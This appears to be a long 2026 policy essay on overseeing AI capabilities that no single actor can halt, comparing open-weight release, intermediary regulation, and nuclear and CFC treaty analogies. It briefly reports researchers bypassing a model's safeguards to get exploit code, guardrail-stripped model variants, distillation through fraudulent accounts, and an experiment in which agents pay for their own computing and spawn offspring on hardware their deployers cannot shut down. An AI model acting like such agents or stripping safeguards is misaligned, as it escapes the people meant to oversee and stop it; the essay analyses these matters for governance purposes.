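# Overseeing AI capabilities that no single actor can halt

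## What it takes to halt an AI capability

AI governance has mostly dealt with systems that somebody can switch off. A company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access, so a regulator who wants the model stopped can go to that company. A growing number of capable systems cannot be stopped this way, because their files sit on machines that their makers cannot reach, and their users combine them with software and services from many unrelated suppliers. People who study the problem disagree about where to act. Some want to restrict dangerous capabilities before they spread. Others would regulate the firms that users still have to go through afterwards, or focus on defences that work even when nobody can prevent the misuse.

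Two events in the summer of 2026 show how widely the difficulty of halting an AI capability can vary. The first began on 9 June, when the US company Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of partners in cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the US government issued Anthropic an export-control directive barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), and Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable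 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, over 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

In the other event, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave up its ability to halt a model. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and at first offered it only through its own apps and programming interface. On 27 July it published the weights, the 2.8 trillion numbers that encode what the model learned in training. The download was 1.56 terabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. K3 is a strong model, though Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* put it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's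 GPT 5.6 Sol. Moonshot can take the files off its page and close its own service, but it cannot recall the copies. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma pointed out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that anyone who has a weight file can duplicate it, run it privately and keep it forever. She also described reported US plans to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Shutting down a model halts a capability only while nobody else can provide it, so even the June shutdown halted less than it seems to have. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest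 in that result, but if it holds, the ability that worried the government stayed available from three developers for the whole 19 days. The order came much closer to halting the more advanced hacking skills that Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5 alone.

### The parts of an agent

A model by itself is a file of weights. To get an answer from it, somebody has to load the file onto suitable chips and run it. Engineers call this inference, as distinct from training, which produces the file. Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning that its developer keeps the weights and sells inference. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. An agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding a supplier, writing to it and paying the invoice. The software that connects the model and gives it memory,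 tools and permissions is called the agent platform, or harness.

OpenClaw is an agent platform that people run for themselves. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*, an enthusiastic account, describes a program that runs all day on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps such as WhatsApp. By default, it reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything needs doing. It can open files, browse the web, send email and run commands. It stores its memory as plain text files on the user's disk. OpenClaw's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it, and users can add skills from a public registry of extensions.

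For oversight, the most important thing about the model inside OpenClaw is that it can be replaced. A user can name one model as the first choice and others as fallbacks, including a model on the user's own machine. According to *Local models*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software switches to a fallback when a provider returns an error. The same page warns that local models lack the safety filters of hosted providers, and that a model which answers a short prompt may still fail at an agent's work. The smallest local set-up in its catalogue needs 8 gibibytes of memory, which many laptops have, while K3's files alone take up nearly two hundred times as much. So the model an ordinary user can run at home is much weaker than the one it replaces, at least for now.

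An agent needs six things to keep working, and a different party supplies each.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | Where withdrawal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer of a hosted model | Downloaded copies of an open-weight model |
| Platform software | The operator of a hosted platform | Open-source platforms, which anyone can republish |
| Computing power | Cloud providers and firms that sell inference | The user's own hardware, short of seizure |
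| Accounts | The email, messaging and other services that issued them | Services that users run for themselves |
| Money | Banks, card networks and payment firms | Cryptocurrency whose keys the user or the agent holds |
| Distribution | Model repositories, app stores and extension registries | Copying directly from one user to another |

The right-hand column describes an atypical agent. Most people who run OpenClaw on a home computer still rent the model, and nearly all of them use an email service run by someone else. Computing power limits even those who own the weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

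Anthropic has twice withdrawn something from OpenClaw, starting with its name. Anthropic sent Steinberger a cease-and-desist letter that gave him days to rename the project and drop any association with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, De Mooy (2026) treats the letter as a response to security problems and writes, "The project was renamed, not contained." The UN University account instead attributes the renaming to trademark pressure. If that is correct, the letter was never meant to contain the project, and it is weak evidence about what a safety measure could have done.

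The second withdrawal affected access to the model. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from running OpenClaw on their flat-rate Claude subscriptions, though they could still pay for Claude by use. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, already offered an alternative. Its *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) told users who had lost access that they could move their agents to an open model, either through a hosted service or on their own hardware. By mid-May Anthropic had brought outside agent tools back to its paid plans under a separate credit meter, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The dispute was largely about cost and capacity, and this report has no count of how many users left, but the case gives an idea of how fast a replacement supplier can appear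 when one layer is withdrawn.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, draw a bleaker conclusion from a similar list of layers. They argue that control can fail even if no layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation in several layers adds up. They distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where the responsible person is known but cannot stop the system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who paid whom by pooling cryptocurrency. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept processing payments. They also describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and launch offspring. The agents run on sealed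 hardware that the original deployers can neither inspect nor shut down.

Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat any governance that works by giving orders to a responsible party. Their evidence on Tornado Cash supports the narrower claim that such orders can fail to halt a program. Sanctions left the program's code in place, but they still cut its transaction volume sharply because intermediaries complied.

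### How a capability spreads

Capabilities reach new holders by at least four routes, and the route determines whom a government can still talk to afterwards. The simplest route is public release. Once K3 was public, everyone who had downloaded it was a holder, and no list of those people exists. Hu and Rong note that within days of a typical release, other people publish modified variants, and these people have no relationship with the original developer.

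An intruder or insider who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or logs, as anyone can when weights are released publicly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology for securing weights as only medium in readiness, meaning that real-world use would still take significant effort. A thief has good reasons to keep the copy private, which limits its spread but also means that the authorities may not know there is anyone to look for.

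Distillation copies part of a model's ability without taking any of its files. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The student model gains some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the research cost, mostly on the kinds of task that the prompts covered. De Mooy observes that it also inherits the teacher's conversational style, patterns of refusal and ways of reasoning. The developer of the stronger model can close suspicious accounts, but the traffic consists of questions and answers, like ordinary use of the service. A later shutdown doesn't undo the copying. After Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, nobody could collect more of its outputs, but those already collected remained usable.

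In independent rediscovery, a second team reaches the same capability through its own research, without contact with the first developer. Published work makes this easier each time. Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report on its training methods and three pieces of the software behind them, according to its statement in *Kimi K3开放日*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Moonshot says these methods get about two and a half times as much out of a given amount of computing as its previous generation did. Hu and Rong point to training on volunteers' computers across the internet as a further possibility, and cite a model trained this way with 72 billion parameters, though K3 has almost forty times as many. Training at the frontier still takes a large, visible cluster, so for now only well-funded organisations can rediscover the newest capabilities.

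After any of these, limits on training come too late to halt the capability. Barnett and colleagues, who favour building the means for an internationally coordinated halt, distinguish restrictions on training, inference and post-training (the later adjustment of a finished model). They write that if a dangerous model already exists, governance would need to focus on inference. They hope such a regime could leave consumer computers alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

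### What a measure can do short of a halt

Halting a capability means stopping its use everywhere. Very few measures do this, and judging other kinds of measures by that standard causes much confusion in the debate.

A measure can slow a capability down by making it more expensive or delaying it. K3's licence does this for some hosts, though Moonshot's motive is revenue. A company that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Detection means noticing misuse while it happens or afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. When someone runs K3 on private hardware, no outside firm has such a record. Attribution means tying the misuse to a person. It usually depends on a know-your-customer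 rule, which requires suppliers to verify their customers' identities and keep records. Remedies come last, and they consist of repairing the damage, compensating victims and punishing the offender. Pertsev was punished severely, with a prison sentence, for running a system that kept operating afterwards.

Detection, attribution and remedies can all work even after a capability has spread, provided some firm between the user and the victim keeps records. How much they help depends on the harm. A bank that spots a fraud within the hour may get the money back, but no one can recall a pathogen that is already circulating.

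### How much a control point removes

Suppose a government requires some control point to refuse a certain kind of misuse. A control point is an actor or input that many users depend on and that can refuse, record or set conditions, such as a cloud provider or a payment network. The share of misuse that is still gone once everyone has adjusted is roughly

lasting reduction = coverage × compliance × (1 − substitution)

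Coverage is the share of users or transactions that the control point reaches. Compliance is the share of those to which it applies the rule. Substitution is the share of blocked users who switch to a supplier or method that the control doesn't cover.

For illustration, suppose coverage is 0.90, compliance is 0.95 and substitution is 0.60. The lasting reduction is then 0.90 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.342, or about 34%. Out of 1,000 misuses, 100 fall outside the control's coverage, another 45 get through by mistake or neglect, and 855 are blocked. Anyone who measures the result in the first week will report a reduction of more than 85%, but 513 of the 855 reappear elsewhere over time, which leaves a lasting reduction of 342.

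With these numbers, better enforcement would help very little. Perfect compliance would raise the lasting reduction from 34% to 36%, while halving substitution to 0.30 would raise it to about 60%. In June, coverage and compliance were both close to 1 for Fable 5 as a product. For the specific bug-finding in the Amazon report, substitution could also have been close to 1, since other models did the same job. The lasting reduction would then have been close to zero.

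The formula leaves out several factors. It counts every case of misuse equally, but the people with the strongest motive are probably the most likely to switch to a substitute, so a 34% cut in cases may reduce harm by less than 34%. On the other hand, the substitute is often worse, which could make the reduction in harm larger. A fraudster who switches from a leading hosted model to one that fits on a laptop can still commit fraud, but with a less capable tool. The substitution rate also changes over time, so a rate measured before the release of a model like K3 is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

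### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

For some harms, a 34% reduction is clearly worthwhile. Spam and fraud are volume harms, which grow with the number of misuses, so a third fewer fraudulent messages means, other things equal, about a third fewer victims. The same reduction can help much less against a single-success harm, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, where one successful misuse is enough.

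When a single success is enough to cause the harm, how much a partial control reduces the risk depends on how many people are trying. If 100 serious attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Removing 34 of the attempts lowers it to about 48%, a reduction of less than a quarter, and leaves a risk that no government would accept. With only ten such attempts, the chance starts at just under 10%, and removing a third of them lowers it by nearly a third. Partial controls on these harms are therefore most useful while attempts are rare or very likely to fail. Dismissing the controls as useless because they are leaky assumes that attempts are numerous or likely to succeed.

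Similarly, having more suppliers makes it harder to block a bad request. Suppose 20 suppliers each refuse a bad request 95% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a requester who asks all of them has about a 64% chance of finding help. With seven suppliers, the number selling K3 on its release day, the chance that all refuse is about 70%.

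The assumption that suppliers refuse independently is a simplification, and it can make a capability look harder or easier to halt than it is. Suppliers that serve the same model, use the same filter or obey the same law will tend to refuse the same requests. If all 20 behaved identically, a bad request would fail 95% of the time, just as it would with one supplier. But the 95% may also be an average over very different firms. If 19 suppliers always refuse and one never does, the average is the same, but a requester who tries them all will succeed every time.

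## The case for restricting capabilities before they spread

If nineteen suppliers refuse a dangerous request but a twentieth always complies, better filters at the nineteen don't help. Supporters of early restriction therefore want to keep the dangerous model from reaching the twentieth supplier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose a policy of nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments have tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They don't ask anyone to stop building powerful AI, and they think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities that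 would trigger it.

### The argument

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can recall a published model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe published weights as "irreversibly proliferated", and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says they come with "no undo button". Other people can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into a model. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the guardrails deliberately removed. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. A developer who publishes by mistake therefore has no remedy, whereas one who holds a model back by mistake loses some time but can still publish it later.

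Restricting a capability before it spreads matters most where one successful attack is enough to do the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and the harm can grow into a catastrophe. They leave open what to do when a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local. They put engineered pathogens in the restricted class, because a pathogen keeps copying itself while researchers look for a cure. They also include attacks on power grids and water systems, whose operators often leave software unpatched for years, sometimes because they can't interrupt the service and sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business.

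Restriction helps by keeping the number of capable attackers small. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as assumed earlier, a public release that increased the number of capable groups from five to 100 would raise the risk of at least one success from just under 5% to about 63%.

Nobody knows how many groups a given model would add, and there is little evidence to go on. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some AI systems without biological safeguards outscore experts on virology benchmarks, but answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Özcan and colleagues compare reports from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both reports concluded that an attacker using the AI of the time would still need substantial expertise in biology, though RAND warned that models were fast approaching the expert level. Both reports predate the models of 2026,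 so they offer limited reassurance now.

The argument also requires that only a few developers build the most capable models, as is the case for now, so that a government knows whom to restrict. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper that mostly opposes restriction. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that this concentration helps regulators because they have only a few firms to watch, they can estimate a model's capability before its release from the computing power used, and the data centres are too big to hide.

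If all of this holds, capabilities have to be restricted before the weights leave the developer's servers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree to ban the publication of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They also want companies to guard weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium. They don't expect companies to keep out a rival superpower's spies. Trying to do so would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They consider theft by Beijing less dangerous than publication, because terrorists are far more likely than Beijing to make bioweapons.

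### Release in tiers

A ban on publishing one class of model leaves open who decides which models belong to it. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a system of tiers. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would develop the risk thresholds and tests, and developers would have to show that a release was safe enough. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under security conditions like those of the UK Biobank, a large store of medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, and that most of the world would then go without them.

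The verified download looks like the weak point, since anyone who holds a copy can leak it. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, the files had leaked publicly. A sandbox avoids that problem but leaves researchers dependent on whoever runs it.

In 2025 developers decided for themselves whether to release their models. OpenAI released gpt-oss after training a version to perform malicious tasks and concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. In their opinion piece, Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard shifts over time. It also only loosens, because each release raises the level of danger that the next developer can treat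 as normal.

### Powers to block a release

Three bills now before the US Congress would take some of these decisions away from developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three share the same basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a testing regime for advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would set up full licensing, under which nobody could release an advanced model without prior approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued against licensing, saying that best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They preferred to make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse.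 Requiring a licence to publish weights could also conflict with free-speech law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Testing before internal use matters for nonproliferation because a thief can copy a model that its developer never released. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, says the emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

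Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, shows in detail how a blocking power might work. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). If the Commerce Secretary restricted a model because such a risk was imminent, the developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Each violation would have cost up to $10 million a day, according to her office's summary. The July version also limited what states could require of developers, whereas the current versions of all three bills leave stronger state laws in place.

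An order restricting a capability can come close to halting it in a hosted model, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 did for Mythos 5's hacking skills. For an open-weight model, the order works only if it comes before publication and the developer is within the government's jurisdiction, so Congress could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing K3.

The Chinese government could have stopped the open release of K3. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard the release as an unacceptable risk, but he thinks they have not settled whether to keep allowing such releases. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech as the final word because it called for open source and openness, but it also called for security and controllability. Open releases bring Chinese developers attention, investment and users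 abroad, and they help companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the platforms on which they would have to organise. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could lead to one.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope Beijing will cooperate out of self-interest. They note that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on controlling weapons of mass destruction, and that after the Soviet collapse it helped secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons.

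### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large industrial plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons that have renounced them do not divert material from civil use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these states accept the checks in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

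The core of the system is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant measures its stock at the start and end of a period, records everything that came in or went out, and works out whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors verify these figures on scheduled visits and rely on seals and cameras in between. The frequency of visits depends on the type of plant and how much material it holds and processes. Gomes explains that the agency can also call a special inspection when it thinks it has too little information. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so small measurement errors matter. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the total could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nothing has been stolen.

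Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s. The outcome is much better than he feared, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme are part of the reason.

The failures are still serious. India made its 1974 test device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology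 to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it, whereas the buyers of A. Q. Khan's nuclear technology still had to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium, which takes years.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

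The negotiators had some advantages. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter of world output, and the same companies could make the replacements. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. The substitutes were acceptable but imperfect. One group, the hydrofluorocarbons, spares the ozone layer but traps heat, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

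The treaty also survived a large violation. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 another team traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions there had grown from about 2013. Investigators had already found Chinese foam factories using the banned chemical because it was cheap. China tightened enforcement, and global emissions had dropped back by 2019.

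It took about five years to discover that factories were using CFC-11, but the discovery was still very useful because a factory that stops using it adds less to the damage from then on. Discovering a problem after a model has been published is less useful, because punishing the publisher doesn't remove any of the copies.

### How AI compares

Both regimes depended on a scarce input, few producers, detectable violations and a substitute acceptable to users. AI meets these conditions much better before publication than after.

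| Condition | Nuclear material | CFCs | AI before publication | AI after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Specialised chemical plants | Large clusters of advanced chips | Only the chips to run the biggest models |
| Few producers | Few states can enrich or reprocess | A small number of companies | A few developers, mostly in two countries | Anyone with suitable hardware |
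| Detectable violation | Often, though Iraq hid a programme | Yes, but it took years | Large training sites are visible, theft may not be | Private misuse is hard to see |
| Acceptable substitute | Civil nuclear power under inspection | Other chemicals | Hosted access, for many users | Users have little reason to accept one |

Even before publication, the scarcity is temporary. Kembery cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a capability that costs 100 million dollars to build today would cost 100,000 dollars in five years. The cost of uranium enrichment has never fallen nearly that fast. A restriction on AI would therefore provide an adaptation window, a period in which to build defences, which is much less than the nuclear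 regime has achieved.

Having few producers helps only if all of them take part. The Montreal Protocol eventually bound every country. A restriction on AI has to bind at least the United States and China, and China's developers are still publishing.

For most everyday users, hosted access seems an acceptable substitute for open weights. It is less acceptable to foreign governments and companies, and the Fable 5 shutdown gave them good reason to worry about losing access. A hospital system in Brazil or India built on an open-weight model would not carry that risk.

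### Where the blocked users go

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, bases his objection on users like these. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so for much of the world an open model is one of the few ways to run AI under local control. If governments restrict such models and offer nothing in their place, he argues, the demand will move to informal channels, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can monitor it. In what he calls the open-weight paradox, the restriction would then reduce what regulators can see without reducing the risk in proportion.

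His evidence for it is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months, which shows that people evade export controls on hardware. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. But those tools were public, and employees breaking office rules are very different from terrorists seeking a pathogen. Hugging Face grew to more than two million public models while publication was largely unrestricted, so its growth can't show what a restriction would do.

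Gomes's stronger point is that researchers have removed safeguards from both open and hosted models. In the hosted case, they did it for less than 20 cents, using a customisation service that the developer sold. Keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent misuse, but it lets the developer close the service once it notices misuse, an option Moonshot no longer has with K3.

Supporters of restriction can reply that if no published model has the dangerous capability, people who leave the monitored service end up with a weaker model. In the earlier formula, substitution for that capability stays low until somebody publishes an equivalent, and then it rises towards 1. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain where no supervised alternative exists.

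The case for restriction is much better for a few catastrophic capabilities than for powerful models in general. A ban confined to expert-level virology would give most users no reason to go elsewhere. But developers can't yet publish a strong general model and reliably leave the virology out. Özcan and colleagues describe machine unlearning, a family of methods for erasing selected knowledge from a trained model, as promising but at an early stage. It is unclear whether the knowledge would stay erased if someone with the weights retrained the model. Until developers can remove virology reliably, a ban aimed at it also withholds everything else the model can do, and most of the people who lose access will have wanted the model for something else.

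## The case for regulating the intermediaries that remain

Almost everyone who uses a large published model such as K3 rents it from a company with the right chips, and an agent built on the model still needs other companies for email and payments. A government can regulate these companies even though it can't recall the weights.

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined the liability of private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant asked to sign off a fraudulent client's books. Kraakman set four conditions for such liability to work, and agent platforms meet some of them better than others.

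Regulating an intermediary is justified only if the misconduct is serious and any penalty a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer is too weak to deter it. Fraud run from abroad through AI agents qualifies, because the police often can't identify the fraudster, let alone arrest him. False invoices sent by a local business's agent don't qualify, because the victims can sue the business.

The case for regulating gatekeepers also requires that they lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop the misconduct. The operator of a hosted agent platform has some reasons, because abusive customers damage its reputation and may pay with stolen cards. But abusive customers who pay their bills bring in revenue, and their victims are usually strangers to the operator.

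Reliability is the hardest of Kraakman's requirements for agent platforms to meet. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent misconduct regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences and the alternatives on the market. A platform operator can suspend an account in seconds, but the customer can then install OpenClaw and run it with an open-weight model. Kraakman's requirement corresponds to low substitution in the earlier formula.

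Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. A hosted platform can log every message an agent sends and every tool it uses. Working out the agent's purpose is harder, since an agent that emails 5,000 strangers may be working for a charity or a scammer. OpenClaw's developers don't see what agents do on other people's computers, so requiring them to detect misuse would achieve little.

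Governments have often regulated the internet through intermediaries. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu (2006) argued that a government seldom needs to reach a foreign website, because it can act on the local firms that connect it to users. For example, New York had little hope of prosecuting offshore casinos, so in 2002 its attorney general got Citibank and PayPal to stop processing payments for online gambling. Goldsmith and Wu didn't expect such controls to be perfect, but they thought that making an activity more expensive and inconvenient was enough to deter most people.

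*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) argues that intermediaries allowed American courts and legislators to regulate the early internet lightly. Companies that hosted or indexed other people's material could remove the worst of it or help identify whoever had posted it. Peer-to-peer file sharing weakened this arrangement because users copied files directly from one another. Zittrain thought companies whose software stays in contact with them after the sale might become new gatekeepers. The operator of a hosted agent platform is in that position and can change every customer's agent overnight.

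### The firms that provide access to models

Kristian Stout (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the blog Truth on the Market. He suggests that firms providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the law and economics term for those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A company that sells access through a programming interface sees new accounts, payment details and query patterns long before any regulator could. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the same blog, likewise predicts that AI governance will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation.

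Stout's main example also shows how much a well-placed firm can miss. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout concludes that AI laboratories should secure their own interfaces before they ask governments to restrict anyone else's models. The case supports him, but it also suggests that a firm able to see abuse can still fail to stop it in time.

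US law can reach services more easily than files. Stout points out that if the government put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to listed foreign parties, an American could still download K3. A ban on the file itself under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court.

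If Stout is right, the government could probably bar American companies from hosting K3 while leaving individuals free to download it. He doesn't recommend this, and regards restrictions on Chinese models mainly as protection for American developers. Under a hosting ban, most American users of K3 would still have to switch to another model or pay a foreign host for access.

### How spam led to three banks

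The best evidence on payments as a control point comes from research on spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined which part of the spam business was hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam in 2010 and visited the sites behind them. They then grouped the shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 affiliate programmes, which run the shops, arrange payment and delivery, and pay spammers a commission on the sales they bring in.

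The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. A card payment passes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The card issuer's records identified the acquiring bank for each payment. The researchers got transaction data for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 acquiring banks.

The rest of the business was scattered around the world. In one case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent an advertisement for Viagra. The shop had a domain name from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil, and its checkout page ran from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and a package arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

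Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam, weighted by each programme's spam volume. The share of actual sales may have been different. They also assumed that each programme used the same bank for all its shops, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

Domain registrars were fairly concentrated too, and one accounted for almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and replace a server on demand, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared. They proposed that US card issuers refuse certain transactions with the banks on such a list, and thought undercover purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts.

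### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits and raised its fines. Under agreements from around the same time, a brand owner could make an undercover purchase and report the shop to the card network, which would trace the acquiring bank and demand action. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years through 676 attempted orders and obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints.

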